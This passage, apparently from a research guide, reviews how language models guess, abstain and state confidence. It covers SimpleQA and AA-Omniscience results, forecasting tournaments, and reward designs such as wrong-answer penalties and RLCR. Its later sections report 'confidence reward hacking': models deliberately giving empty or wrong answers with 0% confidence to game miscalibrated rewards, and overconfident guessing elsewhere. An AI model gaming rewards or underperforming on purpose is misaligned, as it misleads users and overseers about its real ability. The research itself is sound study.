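GPT-5-mini, released later in 2025, guessed much less than o4-mini on SimpleQA, but a prompt could still make it guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave it all 4,326 questions. Given only the question, it left 63.2% unanswered, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When told that only right answers would earn credit, so it should never abstain, it left 1.5% unanswered, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong.

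One added instruction was enough to stop GPT-5-mini from abstaining. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it correctly answered only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. The model could therefore still identify questions it was likely to get wrong, whatever training had taught it to do by default.

### Stating the cost of an error

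The main experiment in the same paper tested four larger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues first asked the SimpleQA questions without mentioning the scoring rule, then repeated the test with the rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A right answer scored 1 point, an abstention scored a stated value t, and a wrong answer scored 0. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t.

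The credits for abstaining were 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. After rescaling so that an abstention scores 0, these credits equal penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The table shows how the models responded to the plain question and their average scores at a penalty of 1. The shares of wrong and missing answers follow from the published scores, because the score at a penalty of 1 is the share right minus the share wrong.

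| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the scoring rule raised every model's score. With one exception, the models also abstained more each time the credit for abstaining went up. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so by default it had abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly.

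But the adjustment was too small. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it attempted at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. A well-calibrated model that followed the rule would have stayed above those levels.

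Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. A model could also fail the test by applying the rule badly, for example by judging that it has a 60% chance of being right and answering anyway. The researchers didn't ask for a probability with each answer, which would have distinguished the two failures. They also ran the models at default settings, without equalising cost, so the table doesn't reliably show which company's model is more honest.

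This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of a verifier, but it counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis. Leading models can still abstain, and they do so more often when errors are penalized more heavily. But users rarely state a penalty, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model's default behavior matters more in ordinary use.

### How the scoring rule changes what looks like an improvement

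The experiment also tested whether a developer would want to adopt a simple technique for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice. If the two answers agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it says "I don't know".

With the plain question, the technique cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and its right answers from 71% to 61%. Most users would probably welcome this trade-off, but a developer who ranks models by accuracy would see only the drop in right answers. The next table shows average scores without and with the technique.

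| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score, told the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The technique lowered accuracy for all four models when the prompt didn't include the scoring rules, and raised their scores whenever it did. Kalai and colleagues conclude that including these rules would encourage developers to adopt such techniques.

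Two changes produce this result, the penalty and a different version of the technique. At a penalty of 1 or more, the penalty alone makes the difference, since the technique raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 even when the prompt didn't state the rule. At a penalty of zero, the prompt told the model never to abstain, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of declining. This version produced the small gains in the middle column. It was possible only because the prompt stated the rule, since a model without the scoring rule has no basis for choosing between guessing and declining.

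In the two tables, telling GPT-5 the penalty raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18, while checking two samples for agreement, without telling it the penalty, raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. Checking for agreement also helped Gemini 3 Pro more, and the two methods worked about equally well for the other two models. Disagreement between samples therefore held information about likely errors that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't fully use when deciding whether to answer.

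### Current results on tests that penalise errors

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, in November 2025. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer carries no penalty. At launch, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic's models did well because they rarely gave a wrong answer when they didn't know the right one, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well because they knew more.

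By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but its net score of 20 put it behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, according to Artificial Analysis. In September, GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44. A revised test in October dropped the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first on it, with 54.

The shares below are calculated from the published scores. "Neither" includes partial answers and abstentions, and the last column shows the score recalculated with a penalty of 3 for each error.

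| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | With a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 knows more of the answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it doesn't give the right one, it gives a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini. Greater knowledge hasn't eliminated guessing among the best models. Gemini, which is also one of the most capable models, now declines or only partly answers over a third of the questions and gets few wrong. Google could have achieved this with a different reward, with later training or in some other way, but we can't determine which from the scores.

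Artificial Analysis calls these figures, 69% and 11%, hallucination rates. A hallucination rate is useful only alongside accuracy, because a model can lower it by declining to answer nearly every question. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model far smaller than the leaders, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%. OpenAI's system card for o3 used the same term for a different measure, so rates from the two sources aren't comparable.

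Developers' own figures also need to be read with care. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of how the available models perform. Astra has the lower rate in both versions, but the correction cut its figure by more than half and Sol's by less than a quarter.

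The guide *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises results from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test asked in 12 languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. Mythos Preview had the lowest share of wrong answers among the models compared (12.1%) because it tended to reply that it was unsure. It also answered 70.8% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, so this caution didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

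On Humanity's Last Exam, models state their confidence in each answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, in mid-2025 every reported accuracy was below 30% and most models had a calibration error above 70%. An error that large means a model stated very high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. However, the organisers designed the exam to be hard for the leading models, so it samples the questions on which high confidence is least justified.

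The same researchers object to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that got every answer wrong but stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error, but it would still give the user false answers, which the researchers would often prefer it to withhold.

### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting tournaments ask for probabilities and score them, so they test what a model can do when honest uncertainty pays. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series called FutureEval in which teams of AI systems ("bots") compete with ten professional forecasters. A question might ask whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. If it does, the bot team's score is

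100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

This is a logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that heavily penalizes false certainty. Suppose the professionals give each of a series of outcomes an 80% chance, a bot gives each 99%, and 80% of them happen. The bot gains 21 points when an outcome happens and loses 300 when it doesn't, so it loses an average of 43 points per question. A team that always claimed near-certainty, as some models do after exact-match training, would lose badly.

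Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. If the professionals gave 70% to what happened, a gap of 20.03 points would mean the bots gave it 57%, and a gap of 0.26 would mean they gave it 69.8%.

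The near-tie applies only to the best systems. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, the team lost by 12.08 points per question, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A logarithmic score also rewards both calibration and knowledge, so a bot could make up for some overconfidence by finding better information. The near-tie rules out gross overconfidence in the submitted forecasts but doesn't show that the bots are as well calibrated as the professionals.

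Numerical questions matter here because the ranges that models write are often much too narrow. On these questions, a bot submits a probability distribution over possible values. The bots trailed the professionals by 23.2 points in the second quarter of 2025 but led by 3.47 in spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The spring comparison has only 27 numerical questions. Metaculus also rejects forecasts that put almost no probability within the permitted bounds, so the bots avoid the penalty for their very worst answers.

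A second benchmark supports the same conclusion but is open to a stronger objection. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on some questions, and a system that copies the price will be as well calibrated as the market. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that an AI anchored to markets will change its forecast whenever prices move, even when the news doesn't justify a change. FutureEval avoids the most direct form of copying, because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

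### Scaffolding, sampling or training

A bot is a model plus scaffolding, the software that searches for news, prompts the model and combines its answers. The spring tournament's winner ran several research tools in parallel and combined multiple forecasts, according to its maker. Combining forecasts can make the submitted probability better calibrated than any single reply. If five runs give 95%, 90%, 85%, 60% and 40%, their median is 85%, but a user who asked once might have seen 95%.

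Combining different bots helps only a little. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Metaculus also combined bots in 2025, when the team lost by 20 points, so combining them can't explain the improvement since then.

Better scaffolding explains more of the progress. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which look up news, run one prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the results. Metaculus reports that the best of these placed second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Other entrants' scaffolding had overtaken theirs. Still, Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, much of the progress came from the models themselves.

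Because the simple bots share the same scaffolding, they also allow comparisons between models. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score relative to the other simple bots rose from 4.56 to 11.32. Metaculus prompts the bots to describe one scenario in which the answer is yes and one in which it is no, so the models have alternatives to consider when they reason for longer. The gains fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that considering alternatives improves stated confidence.

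These pairs show the effect of reasoning longer, but not the effect of the training that made long reasoning useful. Verifier training may have contributed indirectly by making long reasoning useful, but newer models also differ in knowledge and in how well they use search results. Some developers also train for the task itself, as Lightning Rod did with the small model it describes in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Overconfidence hasn't gone away, since makers of the spring bots advised one another to take steps against it.

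A model that guesses by default can still give comparatively good probabilities when asked for them, as o3 did. In OpenAI's own evaluation, o3 answered nearly every SimpleQA question and got about half of them wrong. In the same quarter, a simple bot built on o3 took second place in the Metaculus tournament, ahead of every other model that ran with the same prompt. Search and repeated sampling helped it, but the other simple bots had them too.

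## Rewards for honest confidence and for abstaining

Under an exact-match reward, "I don't know" scores the same zero as a wrong answer, and a guess given with 50% confidence scores the same as one given with 99%. Developers can change this while keeping the same verifier, either by scoring a wrong answer below an abstention or by asking the model for its confidence and scoring that number along with the answer.

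### A penalty for wrong answers

The simplest change gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the developer chooses. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. At 70% the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. The exact-match reward is the case t = 0.

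| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The penalty also changes how GRPO updates the model from a group of responses. In the earlier example of three right guesses, three wrong guesses and two abstentions, the exact-match reward pushed the model towards answering. With a penalty of 3, each right guess has an advantage of +0.98, each wrong guess −1.26 and each abstention +0.42. The six guesses now have a combined advantage of −0.84, so the update favours abstaining, as it should when only half the guesses are right.

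A penalty for wrong answers also lets the model learn from questions it never gets right. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, exact matching provides no training signal, but a penalty of any size gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.

### Training with a fixed penalty

Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. They compared this reward with a binary one using two models and four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average shares of right and wrong answers. The model abstained in nearly all the remaining cases.

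| Model | Before training: right / wrong | Binary reward: right / wrong | Penalty of 1: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

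For the Llama model with documents on the CRAG benchmark, the penalty cut wrong answers from 39.5% to 19.4% compared with binary training, but it also cut right answers from 60.3% to 56.6%. The researchers' headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, doesn't show this loss because it compares the penalty with the untrained model, whose accuracy was lower.

Most of the added abstentions were worthwhile. In the first row of the table, the penalty cut wrong answers by 57.7 points and right answers by 10. If the two trained models would otherwise have answered alike, about 15% of the withheld answers were right, and the share ranges from 12% to 22% across the four rows. These shares are below the 50% threshold, so the model should decline such questions.

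Without documents, the Llama model didn't decline often enough on MuSiQue, the hardest set, whose questions require several facts. It was right on 8.2% of these questions and wrong on 16.0%, so its score was negative. It would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

Supervised training can make a model similarly cautious but leave it with fewer correct answers. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and trained the model to answer "I don't know" if none was right. Without documents, the resulting Qwen model answered 11.3% of the questions wrong and 9.8% right, compared with 12.9% and 18.6% under the penalty.

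Needless abstention is the main risk, and all three abstention-tuned models that Thakur and colleagues tested on Minecraft questions showed it. But two of them, the Trust-Align models, had learned through preference optimization to answer only from retrieved documents, so their abstention isn't evidence against penalties. The third, Abstain-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning.

Some finished models abstain on most unanswerable questions and still attempt most answerable ones. With retrieved passages and thinking turned off, Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 96% of the answerable ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 88% but attempted only 79%. Gemma had also been used to help check the benchmark's questions, which may have favoured it slightly.

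Damani and colleagues also object that once a model learns to decline hard questions, it no longer produces the occasional right answers from which it could improve. This can happen quickly, as it did with Che and colleagues' models, which stopped answering questions they could still solve.

A fixed threshold also teaches a model little about degrees of confidence, since it should answer whether it is 55% or 95% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the same threshold as Wei and colleagues' penalty. They then told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 after exact-match training.

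### Training with a changing penalty

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model directly to account for the penalty, so that it could adapt to any threshold a user chose. For each training example, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated the scoring rule in the prompt, and applied the matching penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 AIME.

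The model didn't learn to use the threshold. It refused about equally often whatever t was, and it refused too much even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. As training went on it gave fewer wrong answers, but a higher threshold didn't improve the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may have made the task harder. He and colleagues' formula gives a group with only two different rewards the same advantages however far apart those rewards are. A group of right and wrong answers therefore gets the same advantages with a penalty of 1 as with a penalty of 99. With the usual division by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty affects the update only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

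### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani and colleagues ask the model for a confidence and score it. Their method is called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

This is the exact-match reward minus the Brier score for that answer. At confidence q, a right answer gets 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one gets −q². At 80% confidence, these rewards are 0.96 and −0.64.

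Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Both required properties follow from the last expression. Only the term −(q − p)² depends on the stated confidence q. It is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so honesty is optimal for any given answer. An honest model then earns p², which rises with p, so it earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

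The next table returns to the question with three candidate answers, to which the model gives chances of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Answer and stated confidence | Exact match | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| "A", 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "A", 99% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| "B", 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| "I don't know", 0% | 0 | 0 |

A bluff now loses nearly the whole reward. Guessing still earns more than declining because the expected reward, p², is above zero for any answer with a chance of being right. RLCR therefore encourages the model to attempt every question and state its confidence accurately. A developer who wants abstentions can hide answers whose stated confidence falls below a chosen threshold, and can change that threshold without retraining the model.

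### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on the same HotpotQA and mathematics questions they used for RLVR. They asked the model to reason, answer, analyse what might be wrong, and then state its confidence. They also tried an alternative that takes more compute, in which they trained a second model of the same size to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The second model doesn't change those answers, so accuracy is the same as with RLVR alone.

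| Trained on → tested on | RLVR: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | RLVR with second model: ECE / AUROC | RLCR: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.07 / 0.66 | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 |
| HotpotQA → six other datasets | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.24 / 0.58 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics → mathematics | 72.9% / 0.26 / 0.47 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 72.7% / 0.10 / 0.67 |
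| Mathematics → five other datasets | 52.5% / 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.33 / 0.55 | 50.9% / 0.25 / 0.60 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error in all four tests, with little change in accuracy. It also made confidence more informative, which RLVR had not done. On mathematics, the second model was better than the RLCR model at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the RLCR model wasn't using all the evidence in its solutions.

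Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering average confidence. If the RLCR model had stated 62% every time, its ECE would have been close to zero and its Brier score about 0.24. Its actual Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for RLVR. A user could not get the further improvement from 0.24 to 0.21 by subtracting a fixed amount from the RLVR model's confidence.

There was no such gap for two other models. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's ECE to 0.09, from 0.38 under RLVR, but the model's Brier score was 0.24, the same as a constant confidence would have given. Qwen3-8B's ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and its Brier score of 0.28 was worse than a constant confidence would have given. Both models had an AUROC of 0.58. Results were better on the six other datasets, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.71 and ECEs at or below 0.20.

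The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR-trained Qwen2.5-7B to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other datasets. The RLVR model had ECEs of 0.34 and 0.39 with the analysis added. Without the analysis, the RLCR model wrote 113 tokens per HotpotQA question, close to the RLVR model's 92.

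In another version, the model first imitated analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 for 500 mathematics problems. This version had the best calibration outside mathematics, with an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy there dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer to a general question and then put a seemingly random number in the answer tags. Adding one line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

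Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidence was consistent across different answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, the confidences should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to that limit on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded it, though by less than the RLVR model's totals did, so the RLCR model could still be confident in two contradictory answers.

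### When a deliberately wrong answer earns more

The balance between the two parts of the reward is delicate. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the Brier term, so that the reward is c − 2(q − c)². Honesty is still the best policy for any given answer, but the honest expected reward becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. An honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success earns −0.12 on average. A model that writes nonsense and states 0% confidence earns exactly zero, because its answer is certainly wrong and it has predicted this perfectly. It therefore does best to fail on purpose at every question it would probably get wrong.

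When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, with no reward for correctness, it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated at zero accuracy. They prevented this collapse by applying the same reward only to the analysis and the confidence, not the answer. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

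The logarithmic score has the same weakness at any fixed weight, because its penalty for a right answer with very low confidence has no limit. Damani and colleagues showed this with a game in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. The model always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence when trained with a logarithmic term. It made real predictions when trained with the Brier term, and was right 34.4% of the time.

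They saw no such behaviour with the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. However, their test questions came with both relevant paragraphs, so a model that gave up only on questions with missing evidence would have done well on this test.

### The conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. They let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. For smooth functions, a reward is safe exactly when three conditions hold:

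1. The ratios f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are equal at every confidence. Call their common value h(q).
2. h(q) is never positive.
3. As q approaches zero, f(q) is at least as large as g(q).

The first two conditions make honesty optimal. Together they imply that the expected reward changes with the stated confidence q at the rate (q − p) × h(q), so the reward can't fall as q rises towards p and can't rise as q increases past p. If h is strictly negative, p is the only best report.

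The third condition protects accuracy. The expected reward for honest confidence grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, it also does at every higher confidence, so an answer that is more likely to be right never has a lower expected reward.

For RLCR, h(q) is −2 everywhere, and f and g both approach zero at the lowest confidence. RLCR is therefore exactly on the boundary of the third condition, and any extra weight on the Brier term violates it. If the term is doubled, then at 0% confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

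Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA with two of the source paragraphs removed at random. The table shows accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

| Reward | HotpotQA, sources removed | BigMath | DeepMath-103K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0% | 95.4 / 75.5 / 32.3% | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9% |
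| RLCR | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3% | 95.3 / 74.8 / 31.2% | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8% |
| Brier term doubled | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6% | 95.3 / 75.2 / 31.9% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0% | 93.9 / 69.8 / 27.5% | 0 / 0 / 0% |

On HotpotQA with sources removed, doubling the Brier term reduced the number of correct answers by about one sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The model stopped attempting answers mainly where it was likely to fail, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath it stopped attempting them almost entirely. By the end of such runs, a model might reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

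The BigMath results fit less well. The model solved fewer than a third of the hard problems, so giving up on many of them would have earned more reward, yet the doubled term barely reduced its accuracy. Hacking can raise a model's reward, but the model still has to discover it during training. Tan and colleagues leave when this happens to future work.

A developer can keep the logarithmic score by giving it a small enough weight and excluding extreme confidences. The lowest confidence in these experiments was 1/202, which made a weight of about 0.19 on the logarithmic term safe. On all the datasets, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

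The same arithmetic can be useful where a false answer would do harm. A developer may then want the model to say "Unknown" when it has less than an even chance of being right, and Tan and colleagues propose designing rewards to encourage this. What counts as hacking in a mathematics exercise could be appropriate abstention in medicine, provided the model openly declines to answer rather than inventing a false answer and giving it 0% confidence.

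### What a correctness-only reward does to confidence

The exact-match reward also satisfies Tan and colleagues' conditions, but only in their weak form. Its f is always 1 and its g is always 0, so h is zero and the stated confidence doesn't affect the expected reward. This confirms the earlier conclusion that exact matching doesn't directly reward overconfidence.

In training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was still more overconfident on BigMath with this neutral reward than with the other safe rewards that Tan and colleagues plotted. The model may have been overconfident from the start, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward caused the overconfidence.

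The other safe rewards differ in whether they punish underconfidence or overconfidence more. Some penalize confidence that is 20 points too low more than confidence that is 20 points too high, and others do the reverse. RLCR penalizes both equally. Trained models were generally less overconfident when the reward punished overconfidence more heavily.

Even a safe reward can lower accuracy. One of the rewards that penalize overconfidence most harshly gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It meets all the conditions, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33.1% with it, compared with 53.1% with the correctness-only reward. The conditions describe what a perfect optimizer would do, and training may fall short of that.

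### How the two approaches fit together

The RLCR reward is an average, over different confidence thresholds, of rewards that penalize wrong answers. Suppose a model states a confidence q, and a rule uses a threshold t to decide whether the model answers. If t is at most q, the model answers and earns 1 if right or −t/(1 − t) if wrong. If t is higher than q, the model abstains and earns 0.

Now average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each the weight 2(1 − t). These weights add up to 1 and count low thresholds more than high ones. Only the thresholds from 0 to q contribute, so a right answer earns

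∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

and a wrong answer earns

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × [−t/(1 − t)] dt = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

These are exactly the two RLCR rewards. RLCR in effect trains a model on every version of the penalty test at once, and the model's stated confidence is the threshold at which it would stop answering.

Wu and colleagues reached the same reward after their experiment with random thresholds had failed. They rescaled the points so that a right answer always earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, then averaged equally over all thresholds. The rescaling supplies the factor 2(1 − t) and keeps the highest thresholds, where a single error could lose 99 points or more, from dominating the average.

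Weighting all thresholds equally, without rescaling, gives the harsher reward that lowered accuracy on DeepMath. A wrong answer at 99% confidence then loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give each level of caution. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward has this form, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Setting every threshold's weight to zero leaves the correctness-only reward.

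Averaging also avoids the problem of training with a changing penalty. Wu and colleagues drew t at random and graded each response at that one threshold, so the model had to learn from many noisy cases how its behaviour should depend on t. The averaged reward grades every response at all thresholds, and the prompt doesn't need to mention any of them.

Wu and colleagues used rewards of this kind to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics, then tested it on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved, averaged over all thresholds, when the model could withhold answers rather than answer everything. The logarithm of this improvement was 0.81 for their model and 0.21 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio rose by a factor of 2.2 for their model and 1.2 for GPT-5.

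This shows that a small model can learn to sort its answers well, but not that it was better at mathematics, because each model's improvement is relative to its own starting ratio. On SimpleQA, which is far from its training data, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though its accuracy was much lower. It gets most SimpleQA questions wrong, so a low error is easier to reach once it has learned to state low confidence.

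Wu and colleagues found another useful estimate in PPO's critic, a second network that users never see. The critic predicts the reward of each response, and when the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the best prediction is the chance of being right. The critic's output at the final token rivaled the stated confidence as an estimate of that chance. Ordinary training against a verifier can therefore produce a good estimate of uncertainty in the critic while the model's answers still express near-certainty.

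### Longer answers and graded wording

All these rewards assign a single number to each answer, but a long reply can contain many claims, some solid and some doubtful. Wu and colleagues extended their method to the individual steps of a mathematical solution. Replacing a doubtful step with "I don't know" would make the solution incoherent, so they keep the full text and highlight the steps whose confidence falls below the threshold.

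The individual steps had no correctness labels, so the training used only the correctness of the final answer. This is a rough guide, because an error in a later step also counts against a sound first step. The gain was also smaller. The logarithm of the improvement on BeyondAIME was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For factual text, Tan and colleagues describe a method that adds a confidence to every sentence and scores that confidence by whether a judge finds the sentence correct.

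Most people would rather read "probably" than "80%". RLCR can use a verbal scale if each phrase has a fixed value. The expected reward is p² minus the squared distance between the stated value and p, where p is the model's probability of being correct. If "possibly" means 50%, "probably" means 80%, and the model is 70% sure, "probably" has an expected reward of 0.48 and "possibly" 0.45. Tan and colleagues prove that under any safe reward, one of the scale's two values nearest p on either side is always a best choice, so a coarse scale loses precision but keeps the incentive to be honest.

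It is hard to make the phrases keep their values outside training, because the meaning of models' hedges shifted considerably between tasks in Liu and Cohan's tests. Damani and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no fixed list of phrases. A second model estimates how confident the reply sounds, and the reward depends on that estimate. Training then shapes the wording directly, but the result depends on how well the second model interprets hedges.

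## Why a well-designed reward can still produce overconfidence

RLCR and similar rewards are highest on average when a model reports its confidence honestly. But GRPO doesn't quite maximize the average reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. With some rewards, this makes training favor overconfidence over honesty.

### Forecasting random outcomes

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found overconfidence when training models to forecast events that depend partly on chance. The model stated the probability of an event, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule.

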